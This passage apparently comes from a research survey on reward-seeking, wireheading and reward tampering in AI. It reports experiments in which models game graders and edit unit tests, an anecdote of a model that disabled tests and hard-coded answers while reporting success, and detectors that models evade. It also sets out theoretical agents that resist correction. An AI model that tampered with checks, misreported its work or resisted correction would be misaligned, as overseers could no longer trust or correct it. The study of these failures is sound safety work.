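The change is even larger when measured in odds, which the researchers prefer for coding style because percentages cannot move far once they are close to 0 or 100. Believing that a grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

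The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made the model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. One explanation is that the model already assumed that finishing the task earned reward. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they all drew attention to honesty.

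The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### What training to cheat does

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks with unit tests, rewarding any solution that passed. Both had learned to edit the test files, which is reward tampering. Højmark and colleagues compared each with the original model on short Python tasks, using the choice between comprehensions and loops:

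| Comparison | Gap in the original model | Gap after training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, grader against users | 29 points | 83 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, average over all three opponents | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 points | 7 points |
| Kimi K2.5, average over all three opponents | 2 points | 15 points |

Turner's account readily explains why these models edit test files, since training rewarded them for doing so. It less easily explains why the same training made gpt-oss-120b choose its coding style to suit a grader. The documents never mentioned test files, and coding style had nothing to do with the exploit. The training seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to do what graders reward.

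The much smaller effect on Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood Research's impression that this model had absorbed its training less thoroughly. The effect may also have been smaller because the documents were all about OpenAI, and Kimi comes from another company.

Research on the internal workings of models also supports Cohen's reply. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others. Suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so that representation was helping the model to score well.

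### How far to trust the measurement

The most obvious risk is that the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others. Højmark and colleagues matched the sets in number of documents, length, tone and structure. A fixed difference between the sets would bias every checkpoint equally, so it could not explain why the gap grew, but a difference whose effect increases with training could. Later checkpoints might absorb the documents more thoroughly, or reason for longer and so have more chance to recall them. The researchers examined these and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the growth.

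Each reported rate comes from a single trained copy. To see how much copies vary, the researchers trained one smaller model five times on different samples of documents. The results differed by 4 to 6 percentage points, far less than the largest gaps. But any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation is probably greater.

Training on the documents could also have had unintended effects on the models, and the researchers did not compare the models' responses to a broad range of unrelated prompts before and after training. They also had to adjust their procedure extensively before it worked, so if another model showed no gap, this could mean either that it was not reward-seeking or that the procedure had failed. A more capable model might recognise that someone had planted the beliefs, although a search of these models' reasoning found no clear case of this.

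The evidence about o3 comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the released version. That version followed the reward tag less often in the odd-and-even test, but researchers disagree about whether safety training removed the tendency or partly taught the model to recognise such tests.

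### Pleasing a grader and wanting a number

A model that chooses single quotation marks to suit the grader might be aiming for the grader's verdict, the score computed from it or the number stored in memory. Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish these. Their definition of a grader includes monitors that watch a model after release, when there may be no reward.

To tell whether a model aims at a passing grade or at the stored reward, an experiment would have to separate the two. For example, the model could choose between two actions. One makes the grader record a pass but leaves the stored reward at zero, and the other makes the grader record a failure but sets the stored reward to the maximum. Redwood Research expects a system that aims at the number used in training to choose the second. The o3 results do not show which action a checkpoint would choose, so they neither meet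 the conditions Turner set for being wrong nor show that he was right.

Even a clear preference for the stored number would not show why the model has that preference. The model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would not give itself away by following such an obvious tag. Another replies that the model may not expect to be caught, or may reasonably doubt that anyone would retrain it over a toy example. The distinction matters because a model that seeks approval only as a means to another goal has no reason to continue once its graders can no longer affect it.

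The exact link matters less for Cohen's argument, because a system that wants a favourable verdict already has a reason to deceive or control the grader, unless it values only the verdict an undeceived grader would give.

### Graded tasks and everyday use

An essay published in 2026 accepts the experiment's result but disputes that models seek reward everywhere. Its author uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day, largely to discuss software design, and reports never clearly seeing it cheat, though it usually cheated on Ozer and Nti's impossible programming tasks. The author argues that if the model treated every request as a graded exercise, it would waste time looking for an answer key that doesn't exist, and nobody would find it useful.

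The essay's explanation is that models recognise tasks that look graded, with a fixed goal and a checkable result, and behave differently in them. The author noticed something similar when repeatedly asking a model to improve its work. When the model received a numerical score after each attempt, it exploited flaws in the scoring. The results were much closer to what the author wanted when the model received the same criteria as a description of the desired work, with no score.

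The essay also separates reflexes from flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex continues regardless of the evidence. For example, a model may keep using stock phrases even after it has understood and explained why the user dislikes them. If it were trying to please the user, it would stop. The essay attributes most of the bad habits people see in everyday use to such reflexes. The contrastive experiment measured something more flexible, because the models' behaviour changed with their beliefs.

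One of the researchers behind the experiment replied that the essay relies too heavily on personal experience, and that other users regularly see models cheat in ordinary programming. The essayist answered that such cheating was compatible with behaviour that depends on context. That seemed to the researcher a far weaker claim than the essay appeared to make.

Other readers explained the contrast differently. One suggested that the length of a run matters more than whether it looks graded, because most graded tasks are long and unsupervised, while everyday use involves frequent human replies. This reader had left a model working alone for hours until several hundred tests passed. The model reported success, but it had disabled 15 of the tests and written the expected answers into the code for another 10.

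Another reader guessed that models also learn to be helpful through reinforcement learning, from graders with complicated criteria. A model that cannot predict those criteria may score well most easily by doing what the user wants. Helpful behaviour would then not be evidence against reward-seeking. Redwood Research's account also allows for a system whose other motives gain influence as it becomes more confident that it is not in training. Giving a model the same task with and without a visible score, at several run lengths, would test whether the score or the run length explains the difference in behaviour.

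Training experiments also suggest that a model's behavior depends on context. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on programming tasks where cheating earned reward. In the original model, without the rules training, this raised the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. The models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat on such tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules elsewhere.

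On tasks unlike those in the training, the models that had learned the rules still exploited the scoring less often than the original model did. One such task asked for a thank-you note and said that the score would depend on counting words such as "grateful".

Turner expected an agent's existing values to keep it away from the reward button, but he was describing an agent that can foresee how pressing the button would change it. These small models did not resist. In a parallel experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The models that had learned the rules gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that the rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did so for only 34% of its harmful answers.

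## Scoring what the agent believes about the world instead of what it senses

Training a system with a reward signal leaves it uncertain what the system will pursue. Some researchers have therefore proposed planning agents whose goal is written into their program and applied to their model of the world. If the goal were to put an apricot on a plate, the agent would choose a plan that achieves this according to its model. Covering its camera lens with a photograph of an apricot would not achieve the goal, because the model would then include the photograph over the lens and an empty plate.

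### From reward to utility

Daniel Dewey drew the underlying distinction between reward and utility in 2011. A reward comes from outside the agent as part of what it observes, while a utility function is part of the agent's own program, which uses it to score possible futures. Hibbard notes that Dewey expected an agent built to maximise reward to bypass its designers' intentions. Dewey instead proposed an agent that applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations.

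Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent shows that a utility function based only on observations is not enough. Including the agent's actions helps in principle, since they show exactly what it has done. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the grid with fake diamonds, a function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then steps to the right, then stops, which is the best way to gather the diamond. The agent would then have no reason to collect fakes. But designers would already need to know the solution to write that function, and it would be easier to program the moves directly.

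Dewey also described an agent that is unsure which utility function is the right one. It values an action $a$ by

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible complete history, and $P(U\mid h)$ is how likely the agent would consider the function $U$ to be the right one after that history. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose a text message tells the drone that the customer is at home, which gives more weight to the function that favours home delivery. If the drone's rule for weighing evidence considered only the text, the drone could choose the easier destination by sending itself a message. The rule also has to consider who sent the message, which the history records.

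### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then applies the utility function to the states of that model. Since the history rarely determines the state completely, the utility is an average:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $q$ is the model and $z$ is one possible sequence of its hidden states. If $u_q$ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, then $u(h)$ is the probability that there is one.

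Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. That judgment came from his mental model of the house, built from earlier observations. When he watches a film, he sees scenes that aren't real, but they change only his model of a make-believe world, which plays a different part in his motives.

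Such an agent has two reasons to leave a delusion box alone. By definition, its utility depends on the modelled state, and faking an observation does not change that state, so it adds no utility. The reason Hibbard gives is that an agent inside the box can't see the world, so it estimates the world less accurately and makes worse choices.

One of his two examples has numbers that are easy to follow. The world contains a value that is either true or false. It stays the same for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matched the current value. It can normally see the value, but it can also switch on a box that shows it whatever it likes. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is

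$$\frac{3\times 1+0.5}{4}=0.875.$$

With the box on, the agent has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The box could display a perfect series of matches, but this wouldn't increase the agent's utility, which depends on the value in the model.

Hibbard's reason does not apply in a world without chance. An agent with an accurate model of such a world can predict everything without looking, so it gains nothing from further observation. It therefore has no motive to use the box or to avoid it.

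The two examples are not a general proof. The approach also needs an accurate model, as Hibbard (2013) concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. An agent that must learn its model can't apply the utility function from the start, so in Hibbard's design it first follows a training function that makes it explore and later switches to the utility function.

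### The fake diamonds again

In Everitt and colleagues' grid with fake diamonds, the original reward function counts the diamonds that the agent sees in the goal area. With one real diamond on the grid, the agent's plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Diamonds the agent would see in the goal area | Diamonds its model would place there |
|---|---|---|
| Push in the real diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Cover the view with fakes | Up to 4 | 0 |
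| Do both | Up to 4 | 1 |

An agent that scores what it sees prefers the fake diamonds to the real one. If it instead uses its model to score what it believes about the world, it pushes in the real diamond and ignores the fakes, because fetching them takes time.

This works only if the model keeps track of the real diamond. Training a model to predict observations encourages that here, because a fifth fake clears the view and the agent then sees whatever is really there. If the fakes could never come off, the real diamond might not affect any later observation, and training would not favour a model that kept track of it.

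The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1). After an update, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent updates to its model. If the function misinterprets certain beliefs, the agent could also exploit the error by acquiring those beliefs.

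How the function treats uncertainty also affects whether the agent has a reason to avoid information. Hibbard's formula averages over the possible states, so the agent never expects accurate information to lower its utility. Suppose the function instead gave 1 whenever the agent thought it more likely than not that an apricot was on the plate. An agent that was 60% sure would receive 1 if it didn't look, but would have only a 0.6 probability of receiving 1 if it did, so it would have a reason not to look.

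### Judging the future by today's reward function

Scoring the model protects the input to the reward function, but an agent might still replace the function with one that is easier to satisfy. Jürgen Schmidhuber was perhaps the first to encounter this problem, in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the program judge every possible future by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. If $\Theta^R_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at step $t$, an agent choosing at step $k$ replaces the sum on the left with the one on the right:

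$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\,\Theta^R_k)$$

Later settings do not appear in the second sum, so the agent gains nothing by installing a function that returns higher values. Hibbard similarly proved that an agent that can rewrite its own utility function never does so if it makes only changes it expects to be strict improvements and if nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

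The agent still has to predict how it will behave if its function changes. One design, which Everitt and colleagues call "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency), predicts that its later self will follow the later function. Another, which they call "TI-ignoring", plans as if it would always follow today's function.

The grid with a user and two parameter tiles, where the reward function at first favours rocks, brings out the difference. With one rock and one diamond, the agents expect these values per step:

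| Agent | Keep the function | Visit the user | Make both settings +1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | Tampers and collects both |
| Uses today's function and plans around changes | 1 | −1 | 0 | Avoids the user and collects the rock |
| Uses today's function and ignores changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes the user and collects the diamond |

Neither agent that uses its current reward function has a reason to tamper. But the agent that plans around changes to its function expects that it would collect the diamond after being corrected. The current function scores that outcome at −1, so the agent resists correction. The agent that ignores changes takes the direct route past the user, who corrects its function, and it then collects diamonds as intended.

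Ignoring changes also has drawbacks. If the user stood far from the direct route, this agent would have no reason to make the detour and would go on collecting rocks. It also has no reason to protect a correct function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its function or to let the user change it. Standard learning algorithms may already differ in how they treat changes. Some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, may plan around them, while Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available behaviour, may ignore them.

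The argument needs three assumptions, which exclude other motives for changing the function:

- The function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change it to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
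- The function scores the state of the world and not its own settings.

The agent that plans around changes needs all three, while the agent that ignores them can do without the second. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent that combines belief-based rewards with the second design has no incentive for either kind of tampering, though they accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many situations. The agent can still exploit a reward function that scores the wrong states highly.

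All of this applies to an agent that plans with an explicit reward function, not to a policy shaped only by past reward.

### Which part of the model is the apricot?

To score apricots in a learned model, the designers have to specify, before the model exists, which part of it will represent apricots. Hibbard proposes writing a description that a program later matches against the model. In one of his examples, the description picks out the variable that the agent can't observe directly, and exactly one variable fits. For the real world, he imagines a function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy, with a name, an address and pictures to identify him. Such a description may match nothing in the model, or too much, since a picture of John Smith also matches his image on a screen.

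Philosophers of mind face a similar question about people, called the problem of distal content. When someone looks at an apricot, light from it forms a pattern on the retina, and that pattern causes a brain state. This state usually occurs when there is an apricot, but it is linked at least as reliably to the retinal pattern. Philosophers need to explain why the person's thought is about the apricot and not the pattern.

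Fred Dretske's answer, in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", relies on having several sensory routes to the same object. Suppose an animal can recognise a poisonous plant by its shape or by its smell. The shape and the smell produce different sensory patterns but the same inner state, so that state can't be about either pattern alone, and the two routes have the plant in common.

But the state might be about "this shape or that smell", one of which is present whenever the state occurs. Dretske replied that an animal that can learn has no fixed list of signs. It might later learn to recognise the plant by the sound of its leaves, and the state would keep its meaning while the list grew. However, the animal does have a definite list at any given moment, and it isn't clear why signs it might learn later should determine what its present state is about.

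According to teleological theories, developed by Ruth Millikan and others, what a state is about depends on what it is for. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. Natural selection preserved the state that triggers the snap because it often led to a meal, so on this view the state is about food, not the pattern on the frog's retina. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle which of two descriptions is right if both always applied together. If nearly all the small dark moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, a state that detected such things was as useful as one that detected flies.

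Dretske's answer suggests that designers should add sensors. If an agent has a camera, a scale and a chemical sensor, the hypothesis that its goal is an apricot stays short, while a hypothesis listing every image, weight and smell that counts as an apricot becomes very long. An agent that prefers short hypotheses should then favour the first. But there is also a short proximal hypothesis, that the goal is for all three sensors to indicate an apricot. If the designers combine the readings into one reward, that number is another short candidate, because all the readings feed into it.

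Extra sensors help against accidents. If three independent sensors each report a missing apricot as present 1% of the time, all three make this mistake together about once in a million cases. But an agent that can influence all three sensors can make them fail together, so the calculation no longer applies.

On the teleological theory, a camera reading is supposed to report whatever the designers installed the camera to report. The theory is less helpful about the agent's own states, which training shapes much as natural selection shapes an animal's. If the fruit and its image always occurred together in training, that history is consistent with a state representing either one, as with the frog and the flies. Designers can create cases where only one is present, but the reward then depends on the image unless someone corrects it. Neither theory explains how to make an agent pursue the fruit,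 though designers can at least examine and change the agent's model.

### Training an agent towards a hidden cause

Arbital's entry on environmental goals, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turns the apricot problem into a programmable exercise. One of the world's many hidden variables, $E_1$, is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. At first, the program limits the agent's actions, for instance by letting the agent output only numbers between 0 and 0.5. Within those limits, the reward always equals $E_1$. The program then removes the limits, and the agent's new actions include easier ways to get reward. The aim is an agent that uses its new abilities to get apricots more effectively.

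Two conditions exclude solutions that would not carry over to more capable agents. First, the agent has to get better at producing apricots as its range widens, which rules out switching off learning after the first phase. Second, the agent must be able to interfere with every sensor, for example by putting a television screen in front of it. If one sensor were out of reach, an agent that only optimised that sensor's reading would appear to have solved the problem.

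Yudkowsky outlines two approaches. In the first, causal identification, the designers would use the statistics of hidden causes to find $E_1$ while the agent is passive, and make it the agent's goal from then on. In the second, the agent learns to avoid tampering. The designers repeatedly widen its range, adding a new shortcut each time, and in the early rounds an extra signal $Q$ marks rewards that the agent earned in a fake way. They then switch $Q$ off and check whether the agent avoids shortcuts it has never met. Leaving $Q$ on permanently would only give a capable agent one more signal to control, like the button that marks false rewards as invalid.

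Yudkowsky thought that learning to avoid tampering was probably much closer to something researchers could try, but he worried that it was an ad hoc answer to a deep problem. The agent might learn only not to interfere with the signal. He was more hopeful that an agent whose goal was the right hidden cause would keep producing apricots if a stranger began to interfere with the button. He had not tested either approach.

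### Asking the model what it knows

Causal identification requires a way to find the apricot in a learned model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, studies a version of this problem in which a model represents that someone has fooled its sensors, but its predictions do not reveal this. Its example is an AI that operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor takes the video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best to them.

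Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and the one with the best-looking video might let a thief take the diamond but make the camera keep showing it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the trick. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, called the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. An honest reporter would provide the reliable interpretation of the agent's beliefs that belief-based rewards need.

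The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people know what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well on the simple cases:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's understanding of the situation into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

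If a plan fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. They give the same answers in simple cases, so those cases can't show which one training has produced, much as reward data can't show whether reward depends on the number on Cohen's magic box or on the camera's reading of it. If people label some cases wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

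Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data by repeatedly proposing a method and then describing a case in which it would fail:

1. One person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then reports what really happened. This exposes a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent.
2. AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that they can label more sophisticated tricks. But teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.
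3. People adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, so they couldn't use it to label the answers.

The last case is a mismatch between how the predictor represents the world and how we do. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, a simple program can check whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. If it represents the world in some other way, there might be no simple program that can check this.

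Developers could also favour honest reporters without changing the data, by rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable. A direct translator uses facts that the video doesn't show, so its answers should depend more on the details of the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could pass this test. It could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

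These are worst-case arguments, so they don't show that any of the methods would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that training on simple cases would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

### Detecting altered measurements

Researchers at Redwood Research tested a narrower version of the problem, in which several measurements should all indicate the same fact. Their announcement, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, calls this version their best guess at the most important and tractable class of problems in eliciting latent knowledge. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets, one of which closely follows the story of the vault.

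Each example in that collection is a short Python program. A vault starts with a diamond in it, a protector and a robber act, and three checks measure how shiny and how hard the contents are and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake, the protector rigs two of the checks and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three checks still pass.

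A trusted set contains only simple programs without tampering, so the checks there are always right. In the much larger untrusted set, 40% of programs pass every check with the diamond in place, and 10% pass every check without it. A detector has to tell these two groups apart without any correct labels for them. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random program from the first group above a random one from the second, so guessing scores 0.5.

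The most consistent method used evidence from failed tampering. If two checks pass and one fails, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues started with a language model that they had trained to predict the checks. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to distinguish inconsistent examples from consistent ones. The hope was that a fake that passes every check would look similar inside the model. For comparison, they also trained a model directly on the correct labels, which gave a ceiling for each collection:

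| Collection | Result |
|---|---|
| Python programs with a diamond | Four methods, including this probe, clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories in which an AI meets a profit target or deceives an auditor | The probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Texts edited according to hidden conditions | The probe beat the baselines but remained well below the ceiling |
| Programming functions that pass their tests | No method improved much on the baselines |

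Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the diamond programs. In their main text they place every method well below the ceiling, but in their summary of the results they describe four methods as close to it. On the harder stories, some classifiers trained only on trusted examples did worse than guessing, which illustrates the risk of training on simple cases and hoping that the answers carry over to harder ones.

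The experiments used models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Roger and colleagues made the fakes themselves or had GPT-4 produce them, so the experiments didn't involve an AI that was trying to deceive anyone. They also used the correct labels to decide which methods to feature, so the reported results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

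The probe is another reason to add sensors. Even if an agent could learn to fool all of them, its failed attempts would leave inconsistent readings that a detector can learn from. But an agent that tampers only when it can fool every sensor at once would leave no such examples, and two of the four collections already lack failed attempts that leave strong evidence.

Later results are also mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag cases where the model's internal activity looked different from its activity on training cases. The detectors were very accurate on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a method for reading withheld knowledge failed on a model trained to evade it, although the model still had the knowledge.

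This result suggests a risk in including a detector's output in the reward. Training would then favour any change to the model that passes the detector, including changes that hide tampering from it. The detector would be part of the reward process, and the agent could influence it through its own internal state.

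## Treating feedback as evidence, and limiting how far the agent plans

Designers can also change how the agent uses the reward, instead of adding detectors to the reward process. Some proposals drop Cohen's premise that the agent doesn't start out nearly certain of the distal model, by building in the assumption that feedback is evidence about a fixed, hidden goal. Others drop his premise that the agent plans rationally over a long future, by making it look only a short way ahead, avoid untried plans, choose at random among good options or copy people.

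### Learning the goal from the reward

In value reinforcement learning, the agent uses rewards to work out which utility function its designers have in mind. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a chess-playing agent. A referee issues the rewards, but they pass through a sensor that the agent can alter. The agent considers several candidate utility functions, and $C(u)$ is its probability that $u$ is the right one. After reaching a state $s$ and receiving a reward $r$, it discards every candidate that gives the state a different value. It scores an action $a$ by

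$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}P(s\mid a)\,P(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

With this change alone, the agent still maximises expected reward. Every candidate consistent with a reward of $r$ gives the state the value $r$, so the inner sum equals $r$. Suppose the agent believes there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. It can lose on purpose and make the sensor report 1. Only the candidate that values losing at 1 fits this reward, so the agent concludes that it has succeeded.

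Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions whose expected rewards match its beliefs about the goal:

$$P(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r \text{ and every state } s \text{ that the action could lead to.}$$

Here $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the candidates that give $s$ the value $r$. After the rigged loss, the agent is certain to receive a 1, but its candidates give that reward only a 1/3 chance, so the rule forbids the action. The rule allows an honest loss, which is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose. Under this rule, an action's value depends on the states it leads to and the prior $C(u)$, not on the reward. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, just as someone can learn whether there is milk in a fridge by opening it but not by deciding to open it.

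The designers have to supply a prior that agrees with the agent's reward predictions in every untampered state, but they don't have to list the ways of tampering. In a toy test with 20 states and 10 candidate functions, the agent recovered such a prior from two states known to be safe. An ordinary agent always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while the value learner kept to the actions the rule allowed. The proof covers an agent that acts only once, and Everitt and Hutter left longer runs as an open question.

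They also acknowledge that some utility functions may directly assign high utility to tampering. One example does so whenever the sensor reports a high number. This function agrees with the chess goal in every untampered state, so rewards from those states can't make it less likely relative to the chess goal, just as Cohen's agent can't distinguish the magic box from the camera. If the agent considered only this function, its reward predictions would match its beliefs in every state, and the rule would permit any tampering. The designers have to exclude such functions in advance.

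### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An agent can also influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who lets a parent decide between two careers. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the goal by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the goal it expects to learn, averaged over the possible answers.

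Keeping that average fixed is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its colour wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a one-half chance that a white victory earns the reward, but the agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer.

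Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable if they define the goal by what the feedback would have been under some safe policy. Suppose they tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write in the envelope itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

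Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further away. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The safe policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defined the correct goal.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner's estimate of its reward | Ordinary learner's true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
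|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is random | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both give the same random answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walked to the mother even though it could already predict her answer, because only hearing the answer would settle the goal. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money, because it counted the money as half right until it asked.

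This approach is less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to decide a lot in advance. They also have to define terms such as "parent" and "asking" for the agent. In the experiment, the agent could learn the counterfactual answer by visiting the mother. But nobody can look inside the envelope from a world where the agent was never switched on, so the agent would have to rely on its own model of that world.

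### How much an agent can learn from corrupted feedback

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* what an agent can learn if its reward may be wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They measured performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy.

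Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that without assumptions about the corruption, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs up possible worlds. For every world in which a state's true reward is $x$, there is another in which it is $1-x$ and the corruption hides the difference. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it cannot tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is false, and it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$ over $t$ steps, so the more it earns in one, the less it earns in the other.

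Treating the reward as evidence does not fix this. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that tries to maximise the true reward, knows that only a few states are corrupt, and can reach and remain in any state. In the worst case, its regret per step still approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. For 100 such states, this limit is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent pursues whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, but the state that gives that reward may be corrupt.

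The agent does better if it can learn about a state while it is in another one. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so three combinations of true rewards remain possible. If the agent can instead get a report on both states from each state, and the reports agree, they must be right, because at most one state gives false reports. In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets a report on it from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt.

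This result is relevant to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. A person and an agent act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows it, so the agent infers it from what the person does. Because the agent is uncertain about the goal, it has a reason to keep its evidence reliable. Some researchers concluded that such an agent would never corrupt its evidence.

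Everitt and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two states. In the second state, a sensor fault makes the agent see the person choosing to stay there, whatever the person really does. Two explanations fit everything the agent observes:

- The person prefers the second state, and the sensor works.
- The person prefers the first state, and the sensor is faulty.

If the agent considers faults less likely than working sensors, it concludes that the person prefers the second state and stays there forever, with the maximum regret. It reaches the wrong goal by following the link its designers specified between what it sees and what the person wants. Everitt and colleagues note that misleading this agent takes a more elaborate set-up than misleading an ordinary one, so agents of this kind may still be less vulnerable.

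They are more optimistic about agents that learn values from stories, or from careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory, because the agent can receive such feedback about any state from many places. This protects against faults that depend on where the agent is, but not against biased storytellers or evaluators. An agent that could corrupt its feedback wherever it went would also violate the limit on $q$.

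### Mistaking means for ends

Even with perfect sensors, an agent learns the wrong goal if its designers misunderstand how people's choices reflect what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

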